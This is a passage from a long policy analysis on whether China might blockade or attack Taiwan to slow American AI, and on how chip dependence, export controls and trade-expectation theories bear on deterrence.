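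Bloomberg's estimates of America's loss are probably too low, because they leave out a crash in AI investment. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in February 2026. If their value halved, and shareholders cut their spending by three cents for every dollar lost, American spending would fall by about $210 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. If the big technology companies also cancelled half of the $670 billion they plan to spend on computing clusters this year, that would remove up to another 1.1% of GDP. America's loss would then be about 5% in a blockade and 8.4% in a war, still below China's. A Chinese ban on exporting critical minerals, which Bloomberg also leaves out, could narrow the gap further.

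Self-sufficiency could close the gap between Chinese and American losses by reducing China's. If China replaced half the chips it would lose in a blockade, its loss would fall from 8.9% to between 5% and 6%, close to the higher American figure. Replacing all of them would bring the loss down to 2–4%, or somewhat more once the hidden trade losses appeared. To do this, China would have to make its own phone processors, car chips and memory in enormous quantities, using tools and chemicals that a blockade couldn't cut off.

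## Would China attack or blockade Taiwan to slow American AI?

China probably wouldn't attack or blockade Taiwan solely to slow American AI. A year-long blockade would cost China nearly 9% of its GDP and still leave American developers with at least seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones. China's leaders would have to hold several doubtful beliefs at once to think this worthwhile. Slowing American AI could matter more in a war that had begun over Taiwan's political status, because China would already be suffering most of the losses by then.

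### The case for a spoiler motive

In August 2025, Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University explained in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, why China might attack or blockade Taiwan to slow American AI. They write that many American officials think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, could arrive within a few years and let one country dominate the others. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that neither the United States nor China could risk the other gaining a decisive advantage.

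If Chinese leaders came to agree, and thought they were falling behind, they would look for ways to slow the United States, just as the United States has tried to slow China. American AI relies on TSMC's factories just across the Taiwan Strait from China, and that reliance will shrink as the company builds more in Arizona. Political dates add to the pressure. Xi has told the army to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, a Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

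Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't predict an attack. They expect politics to matter most to Beijing, and they list reasons for Xi to wait, including a weak economy and the army's corruption scandals and lack of combat experience. The 2027 date also deserves less weight than it usually gets, since an order to be ready by then doesn't mean Beijing has decided to attack. Liu (2026) complains in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that the date distorts priorities and leads observers to overstate the likelihood of war.

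For slowing American AI to be a sufficient reason to attack, China's leaders would have to believe six things:

1. Advanced AI could give one country decisive power over the others.
2. China is going to lose the race to build it.
3. Stopping TSMC would slow the United States by enough, and soon enough.
4. Chinese AI would suffer less than American AI.
5. Nothing cheaper would work.
6. The gain is worth the risk of war with the United States.

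IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly divides the theory of mutual AI sabotage into three claims: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it therefore resorts to sabotage, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. An attack on TSMC would harm American AI even if Washington didn't back down, but there would then also be a war.

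### Does Beijing think AI could be decisive?

Chinese leaders clearly think AI is important. The government's 2017 development plan called it a strategic technology and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon." But Chinese leaders could think AI is important to the economy and the military without believing it will decide which country dominates the world.

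In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, given at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a "new engine of world economic growth". Xi wanted AI to stay under human control and to spread to poorer countries. Xi seems to expect AI to make many countries richer, though the steam engine also had military uses, and China lost the first Opium War partly because of British steamships. Xi also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing usually describes American chip controls.

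The speech is weak evidence of what Xi believes in private, because its audience was largely foreign and no leader would announce a plan to sabotage a rival. China's policies are better evidence. Under the AI Plus Initiative, which Xi praised in the speech, the government aims for over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence by 2028 would probably have set different targets. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also see Chinese developers experimenting with "brain-inspired" alternatives to the language models that American developers have bet on.

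Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise find that China doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" created almost all of the story that it is. They also point to the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. China has since published its draft list of AI technologies for export control, which slightly weakens this last point.

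Some Chinese executives talk about AGI the way their American counterparts do. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The idea is therefore familiar in Beijing, and Xi could adopt it quickly if American AI made a startling advance.

Even then, Xi might doubt that AI could leave China at America's mercy. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed country without AGI would probably still be able to destroy some of an attacker's cities. It could deliver a weapon by missile or smuggle one in beforehand, and so resist threats to its most vital interests. Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident. They imagine AI that finds every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or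 missile defences that leave an enemy unable to strike back.

If Fearon is right, losing the AI race would hurt China but not threaten its survival, so attacking Taiwan to prevent it would make little sense. China's leaders have more to fear if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, but they could respond by building more missiles instead of attacking. China has already more than doubled its stock of nuclear warheads since 2020.

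Nobody can be sure which is right. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary reprinted in Argentina, notes that this uncertainty might make the pressure to act early especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure. Caution seems more likely, because China's leaders have usually been cautious about war, and their last large one was the 1979 invasion of Vietnam.

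### Does China expect to lose?

Chinese companies admit that they are short of chips. In 2024 the head of Huawei's cloud business said that "nobody will deny that we are facing limited computing power in China". The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expected the gap between American and Chinese AI capability to widen as American chip controls took effect.

The American lead in AI is still small. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model alarmed Washington and Wall Street in July 2026. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that people generally measure the lead in months, though its true size is hard to assess. The Institute for Progress put it at about six and a half months. China has little reason to start a war to catch up when it is that close behind and can learn from American models.

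That reassurance is most convincing to leaders who doubt that AI could be decisive. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a six-month lead could become enormous, and a leader who expected this would find a six-month gap frightening. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that China might refrain from attacking because it thinks it can win the AI race, but that this requires the race to be dangerously close, with both sides putting almost all their AI resources into superintelligence.

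Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence, in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about China, because the game's premise led players to take the stakes for granted, while real leaders would first have to be convinced of them.

Tighter American controls could convince Chinese leaders to attack or blockade Taiwan, especially if the controls left China years behind instead of the nine months that Ahmed reported as possible. The controls also reduce what China would lose in a war.

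American talk about AI may also persuade Beijing that the technology is decisive. In August, CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China developing advanced AI. A week later, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the same think tank, urged the United States to prepare for state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. A Chinese strategist could reasonably infer from such proposals that Americans consider AI exceptionally important.

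### Would losing TSMC slow the United States in time?

Stopping TSMC helps China only against an AI breakthrough that needs chips that have not yet been made. In the earlier example of a stoppage that begins in January 2027, the United States ends the year with 41 million H100-equivalents instead of 77 million. A breakthrough that needed 41 million or fewer would still arrive on schedule, but one that needed 77 million would have to wait until the West replaced Taiwan's output, which might take three to five years if the fabs were destroyed.

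Rendall and colleagues think a country would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's leading AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. But by then those systems would be running on installed chips, so a strike on TSMC would come too late to stop them and could only limit how widely American companies and the armed forces used the results. To do more, China would have to attack a year or more earlier, when the evidence would be much weaker.

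China couldn't attack too early either. If the breakthrough were ten years away, the United States would have time to rebuild its chip supply. An attack would be most useful if the breakthrough were about one to five years away, but forecasts aren't nearly that precise. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined estimate gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, while many people now expect this within a decade.

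China's leaders could more easily believe their own AI would be set back less than American AI. In the same example, China loses 22–35% of its computing power and the United States loses 47%, though that assumes SMIC still gets its foreign supplies during the war.

### Rare earths and other cheaper means

China can already hurt American technology companies without using military force. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and makes a similar share of these magnets. Chipmaking machines use them in the motors that position wafers.

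In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Some car factories outside China stopped work within weeks. By July, the US had lifted a new ban on selling chip-design software to China and agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip there. American officials linked both steps to the supply of magnets. In October, China announced much broader rules, including case-by-case reviews of exports for making chips at 14 nm and below. It suspended them after Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of the month. The US in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

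These controls won China access to software and chips within months. They also cost little. China's exports of rare-earth magnets are worth roughly $3 billion a year, while Bloomberg's blockade scenario would cost China about $1.8 trillion, or 600 times as much. American retaliation would add to the cost of a magnet embargo, but China could lift the embargo whenever it wanted.

Rare earths are less useful for slowing American AI. Chipmaking machines need only small amounts, so toolmakers could stockpile them or outbid carmakers for the remaining supply. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also expect China's economic leverage to decline, which will happen if other countries build their own refineries. But by then the United States will probably also depend less on Taiwan, so an attack on TSMC would do less harm.

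China could sabotage American AI projects instead of attacking Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues rank actions against a rival's AI project by how much they escalate the conflict. They put broader hostilities, which would include a war over Taiwan, at the top, above even strikes on data centres. Hacking a training run ranks much lower, and they think hackers could spoil one without being noticed because training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons.

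TSMC may be vulnerable to covert attack. In August 2018 a computer virus accidentally spread through several of its fabs during a software installation, and full recovery took about three days. TSMC first estimated the cost at 3% of the quarter's revenue. It has had years to improve its defences since. But causing a few such stoppages would harm China far less than blockading Taiwan, provided nobody could prove who was responsible.

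China's record also suggests that it prefers to answer chip controls with economic and legal measures rather than military ones. After the controls of October 2022, it complained to the World Trade Organization, barred operators of important infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, and restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Its large military exercises around Taiwan followed political disputes: an August 2022 visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives; an April 2023 meeting between Taiwan's president and Pelosi's successor; and the May 2024 inauguration of Taiwan's current president, Lai Ching-te. If slowing American AI were already an important motive, some of this military pressure should have followed chip controls or advances in American AI.

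### The risk of war with the United States

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training an AI model. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a threatening shift in power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr points out that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared being subjugated.

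Restraint also has a good precedent. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, even though the weapon was certainly decisive, China was much weaker, and the Americans knew roughly when its programme would succeed. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Today, China's leaders would face a far stronger opponent, over a threat that is much harder to judge.

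In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash examine three ways that AGI could lead to preventive war and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They think such a war is more likely to start because a country wants to keep a monopoly on AGI than because a rival wants to prevent one. If the United States developed AGI first, it would therefore be the more likely attacker, and Chinese data centres would be a more likely target than TSMC.

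An attack on TSMC would also give Washington a stronger reason to fight than almost any other move against Taiwan. TSMC is spending $250 billion on ten plants in the United States, and Goldstein (2026) worries in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that this partnership could drag America into a war. Goldstein argues that protecting TSMC's fabs in Taiwan can't justify American intervention, but Beijing couldn't be sure a president would agree while the American AI industry was losing its supply of chips.

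A blockade, which might seem safer than an attack, would slow American AI only while it lasted, and China would have to turn back aircraft as well as ships, because most finished AI chips leave Taiwan by air. Threatening a blockade would work better, since China could withdraw the threat in return for looser chip controls or limits on American AI. But the threat would also encourage American companies to stockpile chips and press their suppliers to leave Taiwan sooner. Beijing has made no such threat in public. Xi did warn Trump in May 2026 that mishandling "the Taiwan question" could bring the two countries into conflict, according to Chinese state media.

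### Hsiao's reply

Hsiao argues that AI is changing Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The Communist Party made unification part of China's "great rejuvenation" long before language models became well known, and Xi has tied his legacy to it. American dependence on Taiwan is newer and still growing. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, AMD's competing system also needs several Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip.

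Evidence from China supports Hsiao's account of Beijing's aims. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor 2026) describes how Chinese scholars are thinking about ruling Taiwan. In August 2024, a think tank in the Chinese city of Xiamen urged Beijing to set up a shadow government for the island immediately. A government that expects to rule Taiwan's 23 million people has a good reason not to destroy TSMC, the island's most valuable company.

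This argument is strong against the idea that China wants Taiwan because of AI, but weaker against Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who also think the aim is political and claim only that AI could give Beijing another reason to act, or to act sooner. Part of their case is that the United States increasingly depends on Taiwan, so an attack would do it more damage. Whether Beijing cares about that damage depends on how its leaders see AI, and so far they have shown few signs of seeing it as Washington does.

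### A rough probability

The next table gives two sets of guesses for the period to 2030. Each figure is conditional on China's leaders holding the beliefs in the rows above it.

| Belief | Sceptical guess | Generous guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI could be decisive | 30% | 60% |
| China will lose the race | 40% | 60% |
| Stopping TSMC would slow the United States in time | 30% | 50% |
| Chinese AI would suffer less | 80% | 90% |
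| Nothing cheaper would work | 20% | 40% |
| The gain is worth the risk of war | 10% | 30% |
| All six | 0.06% | 2% |

Even with the generous guesses, an attack for this reason alone is very unlikely. Multiplying many guesses can mislead, because even moderate probabilities give a tiny product. But the six figures would have to average nearly 70% for the product to reach 10%, and a figure that high is hard to justify for the last two.

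Slowing American AI could still add to China's other motives for attacking Taiwan. If Xi were already close to attacking for political reasons, this further benefit could help persuade him, even if he thought it didn't justify a war by itself or could be achieved by less drastic means. Tighter chip controls and faster American progress would both make the benefit look larger.

### Sparing the fabs once a war has begun

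A war over Taiwan would probably stop TSMC's production whether or not China aimed at the fabs. By then, China's leaders would already have accepted the casualties, the sanctions and the risk of fighting the United States. They would face a much narrower choice between leaving the fabs mostly intact, so that production could restart after the war, and destroying them, so that the West had to rebuild its supply elsewhere.

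The earlier invented values show the difference. Suppose that the war itself causes half of the total loss on each side, and that destroying the fabs causes the other half. With c at 0.05, the choice looks like this before and after China builds up its own chip industry:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value to China of the extra harm to rivals' AI (half of r × R) | +20 | +18 |
| Extra loss to China (half of L) | −15 | −5 |
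| Lost chance of capturing working fabs (c × V) | −5 | −2 |
| Net gain from destroying the fabs | 0 | +11 |

The "after" column uses an r of 0.3, whereas China would need an r above 1.75 to start a war solely to strike the fabs. A modest interest in slowing American AI could therefore decide what happens to the fabs, even though it is far too weak a reason to start a war. Chinese self-sufficiency also affects this decision more than the decision to attack, because the political stakes and most of the losses from war no longer dwarf the chip terms.

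The table leaves out some reasons for restraint. Destroying the fabs would make Taiwan poorer and harder to govern, and it might bring the United States into a war it had stayed out of. China could also use intact fabs to bargain for an end to the war. These reasons would weaken if China were losing, because it would have no prospect of governing Taiwan or running TSMC, and the fabs would go back to supplying its rivals. Iraqi troops in a similar situation set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they withdrew from Kuwait in 1991.

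## Does economic dependence make a state less likely to attack?

Economic dependence probably makes an attack somewhat less likely, but only if the dependent state expects trade to continue as long as it stays at peace. China can no longer count on buying the best AI chips even in peacetime, so the prospect of losing them in a war does little to restrain it. It still gets many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and losing those would harm its economy. How much the prospect of economic harm restrains a government is disputed, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite facing a lot of it.

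### The commercial peace

*Conflicts and the New Scramble for African Resources* (2024) traces the idea that trade prevents war to the French philosopher Montesquieu, who argued in 1748 that trading countries have more to lose by fighting. In 1980 the economist Solomon Polachek turned this into a model in which two countries that depend on each other have fewer disputes. But trade with the whole world can have the opposite effect, because a country with many partners depends less on each one and loses less by fighting any one of them. A new Chinese fab, like a new foreign supplier, makes Taiwan easier to replace.

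The realist scholars Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin held that dependence makes countries vulnerable and that vulnerability leads to conflict. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) accepts the first claim, citing Europe's reliance on Russian gas and China's controls on rare earths. The best-known counterexample to the view that trade makes war less likely is 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war despite being among each other's largest trading partners.

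Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, doubt that the cost of lost trade usually prevents military disputes, though they think it may occasionally deter minor ones. One reason is that governments bargain. Suppose control over Taiwan's future is worth 100 to China, and China has a 60% chance of winning a war but would suffer losses of 50 either way. Fighting is then worth 60 minus 50, or 10, so China prefers any peace worth more than that. If making its own chips cuts those losses to 40, fighting is worth 20. China would still prefer peace if the status quo were worth 25 to it. If the status quo were worth only 15, China would now prefer war, but the other side could prevent it by conceding a little more than 5.

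On this view, having less to lose from war mainly lets China demand more. War follows if the other side doesn't notice the change or can't make the concession. Both problems are quite likely over Taiwan, because outsiders can't see how Chinese leaders judge their losses, and sovereignty is hard to concede in parts.

Gartzke and colleagues think economic ties also keep the peace by letting governments show resolve without using military force. A government that keeps making a threat while investors pull out their money shows that it will accept economic losses. China could send such a signal today by refusing Taiwanese chips that its factories need. If it could make all those chips itself, a boycott would show much less resolve, and Beijing might turn to military exercises instead. They also find a statistical link between shared capital markets and peace, independent of trade. SMIC's progress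 barely affects China's exposure to foreign investors, so this source of restraint would remain.

Chips also differ from most goods because they can strengthen an army. *Microchips and sneakers* argues that trade does less to keep the peace between two countries as the weaker one gets better at exploiting its gains from trade. If China bought TSMC's best chips, it would have more to lose from a war but might also be better at fighting one.

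### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, tried to explain why economic dependence prevents some wars and causes others, first in a 1996 article and then at greater length in the 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*. He argued that leaders who expect to keep buying what they need have a good reason to stay at peace, while leaders who depend on trade just as much but expect to lose it may decide to fight before they grow weaker.

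Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which ended the sales that summer by freezing Japanese assets. Japan had less than two years' supply in reserve. It attacked in December and soon seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

The earlier model needs one change to fit Copeland's theory. L is what China loses if Taiwan's fabs stop, but the war causes that loss only if the chips would have kept arriving in peacetime. If e is the chance, in the eyes of China's leaders, that they would have, the chip terms become

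c × V − e × L

For Japan, e was close to zero and c, the chance of capturing a supply it could use, was high. For China, e is also very low for the best AI chips, but c is low because captured fabs would soon run out of foreign parts. Dependence therefore gives China much less reason to attack than it gave Japan.

With c at 0.05, the estimate for an invasion, and the invented values used before (V falls from 100 to 40 and L from 30 to 10 as China builds up its chip industry), the result depends on e:

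| Chance that supply would continue in peacetime (e) | Chip terms before | Chip terms after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | −8 | +17 |
| 0.5 | −10 | −3 | +7 |
| 0.15 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | +5 | +2 | −3 |

If China is sure of its chip supply, self-sufficiency removes a restraint on attacking. If it expects to lose that supply even if it doesn't attack, there is no such restraint to remove, and self-sufficiency makes an attack slightly less attractive because capturing the fabs would gain it less. In the earlier example, where the other reasons for and against war could add up to anything in a 200-point range, the chance that self-sufficiency decides whether China attacks is 8.5% when e is 1 and 3.5% when e is 0.5.

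China's expectation of continued supply depends on the type of chip. Washington has restricted sales of the best AI processors since 2022, so a Chinese planner has little reason to count on getting them. American rules still allow most sales of phone processors and older chips. China bought 53.8% of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, down from 61.2% in 2020, according to ISDP. For phone processors and older chips, e may be 0.8 or 0.9, so China's progress in making them weakens the restraint on attacking more than Huawei's progress with its Ascend AI processors does.

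Expectations can also improve. Washington relaxed its limits on chip-design software and Nvidia's H200, then cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, according to *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026). November's rule on renting chips abroad tightened restrictions. A Chinese leader who expects the next change to be favourable has some reason to wait for it.

Under Copeland's theory, chips could lead to war in one way that doesn't require China to capture anything. Chinese leaders who expect the embargo to leave their country permanently weaker might attack to stop that decline by slowing American AI. This spoiler motive is too weak to start a war unless they also believe that AI will decide which country dominates.

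### Pham and Scholten on irreplaceable inputs

Phuong Pham, a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, and Melle Scholten, a lecturer at the University of Twente, think that what countries trade matters more than how much. In their example, a country that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel is far more vulnerable than one that exports $1 billion of lithography optics that nobody else can make, because the steel exporter's customers can buy elsewhere.

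Pham and Scholten think the whole network of TSMC's suppliers deters China from invading Taiwan. They reason that an invader can pump oil from a captured field, but taking Taiwan wouldn't give China the Dutch lithography machines, German mirrors, American design software and Japanese chemicals that TSMC needs. They compare the network to the testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have a reason to invade.

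*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), an academic study by Pham and Scholten, tests the general claim. A value chain is the series of steps, often in several countries, that produces a finished good. Pham and Scholten examine whether all international crises escalated, and compare trade within value chains with ordinary trade. In their theory, the inputs that matter are those that go into strategic goods and that a conqueror couldn't appropriate. They add a case study of chips in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. They conclude that value chains promote peace on the whole, and that bringing production home can unintentionally endanger it.

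They used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA). Ide and Mello report in *QCA in International Relations* that the method is especially common in research on peace and conflict. The researcher records which conditions were present in each case, groups the cases by their combination of conditions, and looks for combinations that nearly always occur with a particular outcome. Suppose 20 crises combined heavy value-chain trade with a strong alliance, and 18 of them stayed short of war. The combination's consistency would be 90%. If 180 crises overall stayed short of war, its coverage would be 10%, because it accounts for 18 of them.

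QCA suits questions in which several causes work together, but it doesn't produce an effect size, so a Chinese or American planner can't use it to estimate how many percentage points of risk a given amount of chip dependence removes. High consistency can also be misleading when most crises stay short of war anyway. If 85% of all crises do, a combination with 90% consistency is only slightly safer than average.

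The choice of cases is a bigger problem. A study of crises omits every dispute that dependence kept from becoming a crisis, so it may miss some of trade's effect. It may also overstate the effect, because many of the countries most involved in complex value chains, such as Germany, Japan and the United States, are allied democracies with other reasons not to fight. No past case closely resembles a great power threatening the island that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The study is useful evidence that the kind of trade matters, but a weak guide to how much it matters for Taiwan.

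Pham and Scholten's argument also conflates two effects. The foreign inputs make TSMC useless to a conqueror, which removes a reason to attack (c × V), but a leader who wants Taiwan for political reasons loses nothing by failing to gain a working TSMC. The second effect is the threat of losing access to the suppliers. SMIC and the other mainland foundries need many of the same ones and would lose much of their output without them, which gives even a government with no interest in owning TSMC a reason not to attack.

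### Would Chinese tools weaken the network?

Pham and Scholten write that each step towards self-sufficiency weakens the interdependence behind deterrence. But their description of the industry suggests that the early steps weaken it only a little, because a fab stops if it lacks any one input. If China had a 95% chance of replacing each of the 50 bottlenecks McCallion mentions, and success with one didn't help with the others, it would have only an 8% chance of replacing them all. In practice it would help, so the real chance would be higher.

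The network's hold on advanced chips could therefore last a long time and then weaken quickly as China replaced the last few inputs, which will probably include lithography. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. Taking a machine apart is much easier than building another, and Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) stress in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* how little someone trying to copy a machine can learn that way.

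Older chips need no EUV, so the network could lose control over them sooner. But in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) judged in October that China's new immersion DUV machines were not ready for production use. Chiu adds that American and allied companies speed up China's progress by continuing to service its existing equipment. Older chips are the ones China can still expect to buy in peacetime, so replacing the tools and materials used to make them would reduce its restraint against attacking more than an EUV prototype would.

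Pham and Scholten blame American export controls for much of China's effort to escape its dependence on foreign suppliers. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues instead that Xi's policy of self-reliance triggered the reactions of the United States and its allies. Xi called dependence on foreign core technology China's greatest hidden danger in 2016, two years before the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE. The controls surely made the effort more urgent, but China would probably have tried to replace these suppliers anyway.

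### Russia before 2022

Russia is a recent example of a state that prepared for sanctions and then attacked. After Western governments sanctioned it for seizing Crimea in 2014, its central bank raised its reserves from about $360 billion in 2015 to about $640 billion in February 2022. The bank sold most of its US government bonds in 2018 and bought gold and yuan. Russia also built its own payment-card system and an alternative to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers.

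Russia's preparations only partly worked. Western governments were able to freeze about $300 billion of its reserves within days of the invasion because Russia had moved much of its money out of dollars but into euros and other currencies that they also controlled. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, admitted that nobody had predicted this. Still, the economy shrank by less than 2% in 2022 and grew the next year, although many forecasters had expected it to collapse.

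A government that has suffered sanctions will try to protect itself from more of them whether or not it plans to attack, so SMIC's new fabs don't by themselves show that China is preparing for a war. Russia's reserves would have looked the same either way. Russia also took Crimea in 2014, before it had made most of these preparations. That operation was smaller and did Russia less harm, but Russia still used force without first being ready for sanctions. The preparations may have made the 2022 invasion easier to choose, but one case isn't enough to establish that Russia would not have invaded without them.

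Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is evidence against the idea that trade is enough to prevent war. In 2021 Russia supplied more than 40% of the European Union's imported gas and finished a second pipeline under the Baltic to Germany. It had a lot of trade to lose and could reasonably hope to keep it, which is hard to reconcile with Copeland's theory as well as Montesquieu's. However, European climate policy threatened Russia's gas sales in the long run, and Russian leaders probably expected a short war and a weak response.

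Pham and Scholten reply that Russia's trade was replaceable, and that the country redirected its energy exports after 2022 with manageable disruption. This is right about oil, which tankers can carry to India instead of Rotterdam, but much less true of gas. Russia's pipelines to Europe couldn't deliver to Asia, and in 2023 the state gas company Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

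They also argue that Russia wanted things a conqueror can use, such as farmland, gas and neon. But Russia also depended on inputs it couldn't capture in Ukraine. TSMC made Russia's Elbrus and Baikal processors, and stopped after the invasion. Russia's missiles also contained Western chips. The prospect of losing these supplies didn't prevent the war, and smugglers later replaced many of them through third countries.

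A chip embargo would hurt China far more than it hurt Russia, because China makes electronics on a vast scale and smugglers couldn't supply hundreds of factories as easily as a few missile plants. But punishing China would cost foreign governments much more, and Chinese leaders have had years to study the freeze on Russia's reserves.

### Have chips ever held Beijing back?

China has refrained from invading Taiwan since 1949, and for most of that time it bought no advanced chips there. TSMC was founded in 1987, so it can't explain the first 38 years of that restraint. China shelled Taiwanese-held islands in the 1950s and fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and each time the US Navy's presence and China's own military weakness are enough to explain why it didn't invade.

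The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Taiwan's chips discourage China from using force by making it more damaging, but probably aren't enough to prevent an attack. It expects China would "almost certainly attack" if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage, because Beijing cares more about keeping unification possible. McCallion agrees, and adds that American efforts to strengthen deterrence could backfire by persuading Beijing that its chance to unify is disappearing.

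Chinese law fits this account. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" in three cases, none of which concerns trade or technology: if Taiwan secedes, if a major event would lead to its secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are completely exhausted.

The best reply is that a declaration of independence is the hardest test of whether economic dependence restrains China, and is unlikely to happen. A government that would accept almost any loss to stop Taiwan from leaving may still be unwilling to lose 9% of its GDP to take the island this year, when it could wait. The third condition in the law is vague enough to let leaders choose when to act, and the expected economic losses can affect that choice. Even a weak deterrent could therefore delay an attack repeatedly. The Council's word allows for this, so the disagreement is mostly about how strong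 the effect is.

But that reply holds only if losing chips would add noticeably to the cost of an attack, which already includes the risk of losing the war. The Hoover Institution (2023) calls military strength and the will to use it a core component of deterrence, and treats China's dependence on American and allied chip technology as a further option with trade-offs. An extra American submarine squadron might easily matter more to Beijing than an extra year of dependence on TSMC.

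Xi seems to believe that dependence can restrain governments, at least foreign ones. In a 2020 speech that the Communist Party journal Qiushi later published, he called for China to make international supply chains more dependent on it, to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. He also urged China to reduce its own dependence by building production systems that could keep running by themselves in extreme circumstances. But Xi was talking about deterring embargoes, which is much easier than deterring a war over territory.

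China's response to one proposal is more ambiguous. In 2021 two American scholars proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) describes a disinformation campaign claiming that the United States intended to "blow up TSMC", nearly always without mentioning that this would happen only after an invasion. A source quoted in the paper attributes the campaign to the Chinese army's secret propaganda units, and McKinney thinks one aim was to discredit the whole idea of deterrence through chips. If both are right, somebody in the Chinese army took the idea seriously enough to attack it. But the story also turned Taiwanese people against the United States, which would have been useful to China even if the threat to the fabs deterred nobody.

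Ordinary Chinese people appear to care about economic costs. Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li surveyed mainland residents in 2020 and 2021 and found that 55% supported a full-scale war to take control of Taiwan, while about a third opposed it. Concern about economic costs, casualties and American intervention made people less supportive. The survey didn't separate the loss of chips from other economic costs, and Xi doesn't need majority support to go to war, but an unpopular war that closed factories would be a political risk even in China.

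People in Taiwan believe in the silicon shield more than most of these scholars do, according to recent polls reported by ISDP. McCallion suspects that this belief helped to keep Taiwan's defence spending low. If McCallion is right and chips restrain Beijing only a little, Taiwan has relied on a weak deterrent and underfunded its armed forces, which probably deter an invasion better. Its government now plans to spend more than 3% of GDP on defence.

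## Should the United States keep China dependent on TSMC?

The United States should keep China dependent on TSMC for ordinary chips. China still buys phone processors and many older chips from Taiwan and mostly expects to keep doing so. The loss of chips would also account for more than half of the cost of a year-long blockade to China's economy. But the United States can no longer make China very dependent on the best AI chips on its own. It allowed ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 in 2026, but Beijing let in only a small number of the chips.

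Washington could instead deny China both chips and chipmaking tools, build up chip production outside Taiwan, or plan with Taipei to destroy the fabs if China invades. Each option would change China's capture motive (c × V), its destruction cost (L) or its spoiler motive (r × R).

### Thompson's bargain

In February 2025, Ben Thompson proposed in Stratechery that the United States let Huawei and other Chinese companies use TSMC again and buy Nvidia's best chips. The United States would also close the loopholes in its ban on selling chipmaking tools to China, which would hold SMIC back. China would then get better chips from Taiwan than it could make at home, and would lose them if it attacked Taiwan.

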